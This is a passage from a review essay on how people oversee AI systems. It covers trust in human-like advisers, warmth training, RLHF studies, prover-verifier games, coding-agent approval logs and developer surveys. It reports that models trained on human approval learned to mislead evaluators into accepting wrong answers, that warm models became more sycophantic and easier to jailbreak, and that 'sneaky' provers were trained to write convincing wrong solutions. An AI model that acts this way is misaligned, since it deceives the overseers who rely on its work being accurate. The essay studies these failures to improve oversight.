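The result is 1 if the output was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is how strongly she reacts to it. She starts with a correct estimate of 90 per cent, and then the system makes a mistake. Her estimate drops to 63 per cent if α is 0.3, but only to 81 per cent if α is 0.1. If the system is still as accurate as before, the smaller α leaves her closer to the truth. Over a long run in which the system's accuracy stays at 90 per cent, her estimate would typically be off by about 13 points with an α of 0.3 and about 7 points with an α of 0.1.

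Now suppose that the mistake was the first sign of trouble, and the system is right only half the time from then on. Both overseers check carefully only when their estimate is below 70 per cent. The fast updater's estimate has already fallen to 63 per cent, so she starts checking at once. The slow updater's is still 81 per cent. Its expected value drops below 70 per cent only after five more outputs, and two or three of those will typically be wrong. It could take much longer in practice, because the formula assumes that she learns whether each output was right, and an overseer who isn't checking carefully may never find out.

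In de Visser and colleagues' experiments, the advice was getting worse, so people who kept trusting the human-like advisers were making a mistake. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people abandoned a statistical model that still forecast better than they did, and they would have done better to keep using it. An overseer can't tell from a human-like face which of these situations she is in.

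The effect may not be dependable either. *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* reports a replication in which 60 people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words, with recommendations from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The advisers' accuracy fell in steps from 100 per cent to zero. Trust declined differently across the advisers, but there was little evidence that it was resilient for any of them. In contrast, *Blind Trust* found that people trusted a voice-operated calculator more when it was built into a humanoid, and lost less trust in it when it made errors. Yet a wrong answer is just as much a sign of a fault when the calculator looks like a person.

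### Warm words and wrong answers

Language models usually have no face, so their human likeness comes from how they write. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists several features of their writing that may make people rely on the models too much. A false answer can have all of these features. Some are social, such as follow-up questions and expressions of empathy, and others imitate expertise, such as citations, a tidy structure and assertive phrasing.

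*The Decision to Verify* (2026) tested the social kind of human-like design. Participants answered questions with either a warm or a neutral chatbot and had tools for checking its facts. When the chatbot was wrong, participants agreed with the warm version more than with the neutral one. The researchers think participants did not realise the warmth was influencing them. Some participants checked every answer because they wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for the chatbot, and others never felt the need to check. Participants who knew more about chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong.

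This is some of the most direct evidence that a pleasant manner can lead people to accept errors, though it doesn't establish whether warmth made people more lenient in general or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The experiment compared a warm chatbot with a neutral one, not an eerie one, so it doesn't show what happens when unease goes away.

People seem to overtrust machines even when the stakes are high. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024) describes two experiments that simulated life-or-death decisions under uncertainty. Robots gave random recommendations, and people frequently changed their minds when a robot disagreed with them, even though the robots had introduced themselves as fallible. That warning applied equally to every recommendation, so it could not have helped people pick out the bad ones. Human-like social behaviour modestly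 increased trust, more or less regardless of how human the robot looked.

Human-like looks have the same limitation. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* compared an adviser pictured as a realistic humanoid robot with one pictured as a camera eye. The researchers predicted that people might say they trusted the humanoid more but would be no better at judging when to follow its advice, because a picture doesn't show when the advice will be right. They concluded that meaningful communication improved trust calibration but a human-like appearance did not.

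Other results are mixed. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (2026) reviewed five studies of human-like qualities, averaging about 200 participants each. In one, a mismatch between an agent's voice and its appearance, a standard way to make a character eerie, had no effect on trusting behaviour. In another, making explanations human-like did not affect trust. A third found that warmth increased trust more than competence did when a chatbot was human-like, while competence mattered more when it was machine-like. If this holds up, it would be bad for oversight, since an overseer ought to care about competence. Students made a similar mistake in the experiment by Jang and colleagues, where they rated an AI counsellor as more capable when it claimed to have suffered.

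Unlike smoothing an android's jerky movements, removing oddness from a model's writing can do harm by hiding signs of error. Contradictions are often such a sign, and readers in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* made good use of them. A designer who edited the explanations to read smoothly without correcting the answers would remove that clue.

### Three proposals for designers

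In *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (2025), Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan propose that all talking AI systems use a ring modulator, a simple audio effect that combines a voice with a steady low tone. Film and television producers once used it to make actors sound like robots. Schneier and Raghavan argue that the effect would make it obvious that a machine was talking while leaving its speech easy to understand.

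A robotic voice sounds the same whether the machine is right or wrong, so it can't point an overseer to an error. It might make her stricter, but it might also make her more lenient, since people in Logg and colleagues' experiments gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. She would also get used to the voice, and it wouldn't help her check a written proof.

The proposal has some indirect support from Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, in which people were less likely to hand every problem to a "black box" than to the same AI under the name Morgan. It still needs an experiment in which people hear right and wrong advice in both a natural and a robotic voice, preferably over several weeks.

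In *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, also from 2025, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeff Sebo argue more generally that an artificial system should evoke emotional reactions that fit its capacities and moral status, or lack of them. A design can fail by evoking too much emotion, as when users grieve for a chatbot that feels nothing, or too little, as might happen if a machine that could suffer looked like a household appliance. It can also fail by evoking the wrong kind of emotion.

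This could help an overseer who hesitates to reject a system's work because she feels sorry for it. But a system's capacity to feel has no clear bearing on whether its proofs are correct. Even if a designer got her emotional reaction right, she might still accept flawed arguments. Designers also do not know what reaction to aim for, because, as Schwitzgebel and Sebo acknowledge, experts disagree about which systems, if any, could have feelings.

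It is also unclear whether designers can control these reactions very precisely. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, recruited people at places such as fairs and a museum to chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jackie. Beforehand, some read that Jackie had a deep mind and emotions, and others that it only simulated warmth and had no mind. The first description made people somewhat less sceptical that they could feel in tune with Jackie, but no less sceptical that it could inspire or improve them. Most were sceptical whichever description they read. Banks and Li were studying companionship, so it remains untested whether such a description would change how carefully people check a machine's answers.

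Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that language models should imitate the ways people express doubt, because readers already know how to interpret them. They cite a Columbia Journalism Review test in which ChatGPT misidentified news articles 67 per cent of the time but used phrases like "it's possible" in only 7.5 per cent of its responses, and never declined to answer.

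Of the three proposals, this one has the best chance of improving discrimination, because a model could sound doubtful about one step and sure of the next. This would help only if the model sounded more doubtful about the steps that were more likely to be wrong. Ulmer and colleagues examined five commercial models and found that the stated confidence of some was poorly calibrated, with errors of up to 44 per cent. In some cases the models' confident and hesitant wording matched the correctness of their answers perfectly, but in others the models sounded surer when they were wrong.

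Human expressions of doubt are also imprecise. In studies that Ulmer and colleagues cite, people used or understood the word "possible" to mean anything from a 17 to an 89 per cent chance. People also hedge for reasons unrelated to probability, such as politeness to a boss. A model that copied these habits faithfully would express doubt just as unreliably.

A more serious objection is that a human-sounding "I'm not sure" may lead readers to assume that the model is unsure about the things a person would find hard, and to relax about the rest. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) compared the uncertainty of 30 models with that of people who had answered the same questions. The correlation was generally weak to moderate. It was weaker in models trained to follow instructions, which were also less well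 calibrated. All 30 models were far smaller than today's leading models, which may behave differently. Moore and colleagues point out that a mismatch could be useful, because a person and a model that are unsure about different things can each help where the other is unsure. But this works only if the person knows that the model's uncertainty differs from her own.

Hedging may also protect a model's reputation more than it protects the reader. Research that Ulmer and colleagues review found that confident speakers lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong, while trust in speakers who hedge holds up better. That is fair if the hedges were informative, but if a model hedges everywhere, readers may forgive its errors even though the hedges gave them no useful warning.

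There is some evidence that human-like phrasing helps. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions and answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers included first-person doubts such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with the system less and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal versions such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Researchers have not yet established whether human-like doubt works better than a percentage carrying the same information, or whether readers still pay attention to it after many answers.

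## Studies of models trained to satisfy human readers

Names and voices change how a system presents itself. Developers can go further and train a language model to write the way readers like best. If readers dislike reasoning that seems slightly off, this training should remove the oddness from the text before an overseer sees it.

### How training on human approval works

Developers usually do this with a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score, r. They fit the scores so that

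P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

An answer that the reward model scores one point higher than another should win about 73 per cent of comparisons. The language model then generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a small penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

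This process rewards correctness only as far as the people comparing answers can recognise it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, point out that experts without a time limit would judge best but cost too much. Developers therefore rely on people with little time, and then on a reward model that imitates those people, including their weaknesses.

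Suppose readers in effect give an answer one point for being right and one for sounding normal. A wrong answer that sounds odd scores 0. The model can gain a point by correcting the error or by rewording the answer to sound normal, and rewording may well be easier.

Removing the oddness could make checking harder or easier. If 60 per cent of wrong answers and 20 per cent of right ones sound odd, a reader who rejected answers for that reason alone would have a d′ of about 1.1. If training reduces both figures to 5 per cent, oddness no longer helps readers find errors, even if the model makes as many as before. But if 40 per cent of both had sounded odd before training, the oddness was only a distraction, and readers should judge better without it. Training on approval removes the oddness in either case, because people prefer answers without it.

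### Approval without accuracy

Wen and colleagues ran an early test of whether this training makes errors harder to catch. In one task, evaluators had three minutes to choose the correct one of two answers to a question about a long passage. They could see the passage, a model's choice and its argument for that choice. In the other task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew the programming language, and paid them more for correct judgements. Evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

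The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model built for that task and once with one built from people's general preferences between chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, which roughly imitated how the students checked programs. The results were as follows:

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | Judgements that were mistaken, before → after |
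|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Evaluators approved more of the outputs after training, but the outputs were hardly more correct. For programs, approval rose by 14.3 percentage points and mistaken judgements rose by 14.4, so nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs. The evaluators had become worse at telling right programs from wrong ones, not just more lenient, because greater leniency would have led them to accept more of the right programs too. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people far less often.

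Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since seriously criticised the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025). They found that the experiment's code cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the right answer to about 87 per cent of the reading questions. The reward models never received the passages. If a model cannot work out the right answer and gets no extra reward for giving it, training can only teach it to sound convincing. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

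Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward, but they supplied the missing text, used a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, compared with staying at about 50 in the original experiment. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retest the other two settings, so nobody knows how often people would accept the repaired model's remaining errors. They don't dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and they say this has happened in commercial systems trained on feedback from users.

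Given this criticism, the original experiment is poor evidence about ordinary training, where the reward model can usually see the material. It is better evidence about training where the reward can't distinguish right from wrong, which may be a realistic worry for very difficult work, such as a proof that the people comparing answers cannot follow. The repaired experiment suggests that approval and accuracy can rise together when the reward model and the language model have the information they need.

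### Warmer models and more errors

Developers also train models to have a particular manner. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested the effect of a warm manner on five models in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026, first released in 2025). They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 real chatbot replies to sound like a caring friend without changing the content, then trained each model to imitate the rewritten replies. This gives models a manner that many users like, but it is not training on approval, because nobody compared answers.

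The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on all four sets of test questions. The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 per cent. The warm models' rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points. When the user's message expressed sadness, the gap widened to 11.9 points.

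Warmth also increased sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users' mistaken beliefs. When users included a wrong answer with their question, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. If an overseer tells a warm model what she suspects the answer is, the model may therefore agree with her even when she is wrong.

A warmer model could increase the number of missed errors in two ways, by making more errors and by making its overseer less likely to flag them. The imaginary overseer with a d′ of 1 and a threshold of 0 checks 1,000 outputs and misses 31 of the 100 errors. If warmth adds 74 errors, she misses 54 of the 174. If it also leads her to raise her threshold to 0.5, she misses 87. The higher threshold is an assumption, because Ibrahim and colleagues measured the models' errors but not how people responded to them, though an earlier experiment found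 that people agreed more with a warm chatbot when it was wrong.

Training on any new text can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, which suggests that warmth caused most of the harm. The researchers acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways.

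Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute this explanation. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, either in their original wording or rewritten to sound warm. Training on the original wording also did harm. One model's score on school mathematics fell from 39 to 25 per cent with the original wording but rose to 41 per cent with the warm version. Across the three models and the four tests most like those in the earlier study, the warm version scored higher than the original wording seven times, lower four times and the same once. They conclude that the main cause of the declines is a mismatch between long conversations and short test questions.

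The two studies' results may differ because Shi and colleagues used smaller models and about ten times as many conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues noticed that only their smallest model lost general knowledge, so any retraining may harm small models more.

Shi and colleagues' other results suggest that warmth is still partly to blame. When the training examples resembled the test questions, warmth did little harm to most scores. But all three warm models scored 9 to 23 points worse on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. In a preliminary experiment, they rewarded one small model directly for empathy, which is closer to training on approval. The model became more empathetic but less honest and worse at recalling facts, though they trained it only once.

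Developers may be able to avoid much of the loss of accuracy by making models warm only where warmth is useful. Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply, and its trivia score fell from 73 to 62 per cent. It got its best trivia score when they told it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts.

Warmth training may also make models less safe. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that it makes models easier to trick into producing harmful material. Ibrahim and colleagues had found no such change on their one test of harmful requests. Cheung and Yang ask whether the weakness comes from empathy itself or from the way researchers build the training data, and test replacement data in which disagreeable users receive warm, calming replies.

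### Training a model to be checkable

A model can also learn to write solutions that a weaker checker can verify. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems.

The researchers first trained a model with rewards only for correct answers. It became very accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways at once, and its text eventually became almost unintelligible while its answers were still right. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, and they became slower and less accurate as training went on. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve, which is where an overseer is most needed.

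To train for checkability, the researchers worked in rounds. In each round, they trained a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then trained a larger model, the prover, to play two roles. It received the highest reward as a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and as a "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that did so. The next verifier then trained on the new solutions, including the deceptive ones.

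The aim is to achieve both completeness and soundness. Completeness means the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a sneaky prover of the same kind could write. An overseer who met both conditions would have a hit rate of 100 per cent and a false-rejection rate of zero. Neither models nor people can achieve this, so the researchers looked for improvement.

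The verifiers became harder to fool and better at picking correct solutions from sets that were half correct and half incorrect. The benefit also seemed to carry over to people. Over successive rounds of training, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those of the model before training, and more of them were correct.

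This is the best evidence that developers can remove an off-putting manner and improve oversight. However, contractors also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. If most of the helpful solutions were right, contractors could have produced both trends by accepting more solutions of both kinds. The sneaky solutions had also become subtler, which is a simpler explanation for the second trend. That trend also came from a pilot study with design flaws. The trends therefore do not show how much people's d′ improved.

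*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes between an average error rate over a set of tasks and a limit on false acceptance that holds against every strategy. The contractors' results are averages over easy problems with known answers, so they offer no guarantee about a difficult proof or a model that has found a new way to mislead.

Training the model to write checkable solutions also made it less accurate than training it for correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that accuracy was about 60 per cent instead of 80. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem in its own way and another rewrite the solution for readers.

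Kim and Lee built such a translator with smaller models. The solver got 57.0 per cent of the test problems right, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9 per cent. A model that had to be correct and checkable at once got 22.3 per cent. The translator nearly always kept the solver's answer, even when it was wrong, so readers still have to catch those errors. The translations generally became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check them more easily.

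### Pleasant text and checkable text

A text is pleasant if people like reading it, and checkable if a reader with limited time can accept it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. A chatbot might tell a parent who asks about a child's medicine that they are doing a wonderful job and that 200 milligrams will be fine. A more checkable answer would give the child's weight, the dose per kilogram and the multiplication. It may be duller, but the parent can compare the weight and the dose with the label and see a mistake in the multiplication.

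Reasoning that is pleasant to read can make readers accept right and wrong answers alike, while reasoning that is easy to check should make them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. A clear layout often helps with both. But earlier experiments found that summaries of reasoning traces were much less frustrating than the raw traces and no more useful for judging answers.

Kirchner and colleagues roughly compared training for a checker's approval with training for checkability. In one version, they removed the two roles and rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, much as ordinary training on approval does. The verifiers still became somewhat harder to fool, but contractors' accuracy did not change significantly from round to round. This result came from a flawed pilot study, so it is only weak evidence that approval alone is not enough.

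Removing whatever makes readers uneasy could therefore be harmless or even helpful if the new text makes errors easier to see. An overseer who finds a model's proofs less strange than last year's can't tell from that whether its developers trained it to write proofs that are easy to check or just proofs that sound right.

### Whether lost unease explains the results

None of these experiments measured readers' unease. Wen and colleagues recorded evaluators' judgements, confidence and effort. Kirchner and colleagues recorded accuracy and time. Ibrahim and colleagues had people rate how warm the models sounded, and Shi and colleagues had them rate empathy. Training models on approval can lead people to accept more errors, at least when the reward is poor, but it is unknown whether they do so because they have stopped feeling uneasy.

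Wen and colleagues' figures on effort are evidence against one version of that explanation, in which unease made evaluators careful and they checked less once the model's training removed it. In the reading task, evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after training, so the time limit may have hidden a change. In the programming task, they missed more errors in the trained model's programs even though they spent slightly longer on them, 558 seconds on average compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests.

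Unease could instead have helped evaluators notice particular errors, and training could have removed that clue without making evaluators lazier. To test this, researchers could ask a separate group of readers to rate how eerie they find each wrong answer from before and after training. If the explanation is right, evaluators' acceptance of errors should have risen most on the questions where eeriness fell most.

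## Logs, surveys and interviews from everyday use

Most of the experiments on trust and advice were short, but people at work may check the same AI system for months. The most detailed records of this checking come from coding agents, AI systems that write software by editing files and running commands on the user's computer. Their logs record what users approved and when users stepped in, but not how users felt.

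### Approving more and interrupting more

In early 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked permission before each action unless the user turned on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with about 750 did so in more than 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions.

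As users gain experience, they use automatic approval more but also interrupt the agent more often. Complacency would be the obvious explanation for the first change alone. Anthropic thinks that practised users instead stop vetting each step and watch for trouble, which would explain both. But the rise in interruptions does not necessarily mean that users catch more errors. Beginners can refuse a bad action when the agent asks about it, so they have less need to interrupt.

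Suppose the agent makes an error in 20 of every 100 turns. A beginner refuses the bad action in 7 of them and interrupts in another 5. Later she approves everything automatically and interrupts in 9. Her interruptions have nearly doubled, but she now stops 9 errors instead of 12. If she had refused only 2 bad actions as a beginner, she would have improved, from stopping 7 errors to stopping 9. We can't tell these cases apart from the logs, because they don't record how many errors got past her.

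Many interruptions also had nothing to do with errors. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 per cent, users stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent because the user had already received enough help.

The experienced users were also unusual. The comparison covered only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. People who found the agent unsettling or unreliable may have stopped using it long before that. If so, average trust would rise with experience even if no individual became more trusting.

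The agent was improving over the same months. Among Anthropic's own staff, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that the share devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent between October and April. Users who relaxed during that time may have been responding sensibly to a better product.

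The same analysis suggests that handing over more work isn't always careless. Claude took about 12 actions per instruction from experts and 5 per instruction from novices. There was firm evidence of success, such as passing tests, in 28 to 33 per cent of sessions for users of intermediate skill or above and 15 per cent for novices. However, a model rated expertise partly by whether users corrected Claude or Claude corrected them, so the ratings already included some skill at oversight. Passing tests is also weak evidence that the code was sound, since all the hidden defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment passed the automatic checks.

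### Objections and security flaws

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside Anthropic, gathered almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their work with coding agents. Users of Claude Code interrupted it in 4.5 per cent of turns and objected to what it had done, for example by correcting it or reporting a failure, in another 46 per cent. These users were hardly passive, though developers who volunteer to publish their sessions may be more careful than most.

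Baumann and colleagues compared vibe coding sessions, in which the agent wrote more than 99 per cent of the final code, with sessions in which person and agent both contributed. Vibe coders kept 65 per cent of the lines the agent wrote, and the others kept 56 per cent. The researchers point out that vibe coders may have kept more because the agent wrote better code for them, or because they looked at it less closely.

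The security results favour the second explanation. An automatic scanner found that vibe coding introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when the person and the AI both contributed. This is not proof, because the two kinds of session may have involved different projects. But vibe coders objected about as often as everyone else, which suggests that the number of objections is a poor measure of how many errors people catch, since someone can object to the colour of a button and still miss a security flaw in the login page.

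Nobody asked these developers whether the agent made them uneasy. But the collection includes the agent's reasoning traces from more than 6,600 sessions. Researchers could ask other readers to rate how eerie the traces are, and then check whether the developers objected more after eerier traces and whether those objections were right.

### Approving a dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. That could be excellent oversight if the other 3 per cent were the only bad requests. Users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans. Plans are closer to reasoning than single commands are, so people may read them more critically. But a user can also reject a sound plan because she wants something else.

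To see whether people read the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these figures to promote an automatic check that replaces most human approval, so it had a reason to make human review look bad. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and they might have been more careful with their own files. Even so, they missed six out of seven clearly dangerous commands, which is a very poor result.

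The decline during a session could mean either that testers got worse at telling dangerous commands from safe ones or that they became readier to approve anything. The announcement doesn't report how often they rejected safe commands, so it can't settle which. Suppose they rejected 3 per cent of safe commands early on, the rate at which ordinary users reject requests. Their d′, which measures how well they told the two kinds apart, was then about 0.9. If they still rejected 3 per cent later, it had fallen to about 0.2, but if they rejected only half a per cent, it had stayed at about 0.9 and they had just become readier to approve.

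Fading unease is unlikely to have caused this decline. A request to run a command is only a line or two of text, so its manner has little chance to seem strange, and fifty requests in one session would tire anyone. In the experiments with the Furhat robot, the discomfort that wore off was with the robot's face, and it took weeks to fade.

Any organisation could run a test like Anthropic's on its own reviewers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends showing reviewers incorrect proposals that are blocked from taking effect. It also recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals. Those records take less work to collect, but only the planted errors show what share of errors reviewers catch. A bank that added some sound proposals and counted how many its reviewers rejected could also measure how well they tell sound proposals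 from incorrect ones.

### Falling trust and rising use

Surveys cover far more people than these logs, but they record what people say they do. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, runs the largest regular survey of programmers. In 2025, 46 per cent of respondents distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33 per cent trusted it, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). Trust had been 43 per cent a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reported a similar fall, from 40 per cent to 29 per cent.

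Meanwhile, the share of developers using the tools rose from 44 per cent in 2023 to 62 per cent in 2024 and 79 per cent in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

Developers may have used AI more and trusted it less because they were learning its faults. But new users could also have lowered the average. If only users had answered the question about trust, the number who trusted AI would have gone from about 27 of every 100 developers in 2024 (43 per cent of 62 users) to about 26 in 2025 (33 per cent of 79). The fall in the average could then have come almost entirely from 17 distrustful new users, with hardly any earlier user changing her mind. That is an extreme case, but it is consistent with the published averages.

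Developers' most common complaint about AI in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey was "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite". ADTmag, quoting the survey's section on AI, reports that 66 per cent chose it. Stack Overflow's announcement puts that figure at 45 per cent and gives 66 per cent as the share who spend more time fixing such code, so two answers may be mixed up in the announcement. Almost-right code resembles the near-human reasoning that might make an overseer uneasy, but the complaint was about wasted time, and developers could complain only about errors they had noticed.

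In 2026, Stack Overflow asked about trust differently. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) gives these answers from 14,304 people:

| How far people trust AI output at work | Share |
|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16% |
| Not for most tasks | 12% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 7% |

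The 87 per cent of respondents who told Stack Overflow in 2026 that they had some trust in AI's output cannot be compared with the 31 per cent in 2025, although Stack Overflow calls the difference "a huge increase". A developer who trusts AI only for low-risk tasks counts towards the 87 per cent, but with the same opinion she might well have said in 2025 that she distrusted its accuracy. General attitudes seem to have changed much less, with 60 per cent of respondents viewing AI favourably in 2025 and 62 per cent in 2026.

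Trusting output that is easy to verify is a more sensible policy than blanket distrust or overtrust. Developers also seem to adjust their use to the stakes. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67 per cent of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know, but only 20 per cent use it to deploy, run or repair live systems. Whether the policy works depends on how well people judge what they have verified. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, most participants who missed a defect were confident in the result.

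Respondents choose to take part in the survey and mostly hear about it through Stack Overflow's own website, blog and emails (Our World in Data, *Share of professional software developers using AI tools*, 2026), so they are not a random sample. Many developers now ask a chatbot the simple questions they used to look up on Stack Overflow, so the keenest AI users may be the most likely to miss the survey. That could help explain why trust fell in 2025 even though the meta-analyses of experiments found that aversion to AI was declining.

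### Why people stop using AI, or carry on despite distrust

In December 2024 and January 2025, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false but plausible statements by ChatGPT (*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 2025). Most of the questions were open-ended. Of the 187 people who used systems like ChatGPT, 49 per cent said that these falsehoods had not changed their trust, 20 per cent reported a small loss of trust and 31 per cent a large one.

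Most people kept using ChatGPT and said they checked its answers when a mistake would matter. One participant reported trusting it 100 per cent when a wrong answer was acceptable, and 70 to 80 per cent when the answer had to be correct. Higher stakes don't make an answer less likely to be true, but they should raise the threshold for accepting it, which is probably what the participant meant.

A small group responded by avoiding AI, either altogether or for certain uses. One person who saw an example of a falsehood during the survey wondered about giving up ChatGPT completely. Withdrawal is the closest response here to blanket distrust, since people who stop asking lose the good answers along with the bad. It may still be reasonable for someone who can't tell good answers from bad ones. Ryser and colleagues also found that some who stayed away valued thinking for themselves, which has little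 to do with how often the AI is wrong.

In a rare description of unease guiding a decision to check, one survey participant wrote, "If the answers seem strange to me, I follow my gut instinct." Another checked answers only when they seemed wrong or unclear. Ryser and colleagues recommend using such intuition when verification isn't feasible, but warn that it can mislead. Nobody tested whether answers that seemed strange were wrong more often than others. Among participants who had encountered a falsehood, only about 5 per cent said they had recognised it by intuition or common sense, while 58 per cent mentioned the poor quality of the content. Participants mainly reported feeling annoyance and concern, but the survey had no question about eeriness.

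People's accounts of their own checking may also be unreliable. In the survey, 38 per cent said they always verified what ChatGPT told them, but some who said they checked everything also admitted accepting its summaries uncritically.

Distrust of AI does not necessarily reduce reliance on it. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, January 2026) reports interviews with eight computer science graduate students, who compared explanations of electrical engineering written by people and by AI. The students trusted teaching assistants more than AI but were reluctant to ask them for help, for fear of looking incompetent. They thought AI made things up and was bad at mathematics, but they used it a great deal because it was private and always available. "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option," one student said.

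The discomfort that affected these students' behaviour was with people. They might have used AI just as much even if an eerie manner had lowered their trust in it further, because the teaching assistants would have been no easier to approach. Pal and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers from one field and relied on their own accounts of their habits, so the study can't show how common this is. But the interviews suggest one reason trust and use could move in opposite directions in the developer surveys, which is that a programmer with a deadline may have no better option than a tool she distrusts.

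### Physics answers and a computer-checked proof

Users in these surveys worried about accepting wrong answers, but experts who check the strongest models increasingly risk rejecting right ones. In *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer to 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. Several of its answers were at first counted as wrong because they differed from the human solutions, but further checking showed that the model was right and the human solutions contained errors.

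When a system is more accurate than the person checking it, disagreement is weak evidence that the system is wrong. Suppose a physicist gets 90 per cent of calculations right and a model gets 98 per cent right, and their errors are unrelated. When their answers differ, the model is right about 83 per cent of the time. The physicist should still look again, since at least one of them has made a mistake, but she should check her own working first. A feeling that the model's argument is wrong would deserve even less weight than a different answer, unless such feelings had proved reliable before.

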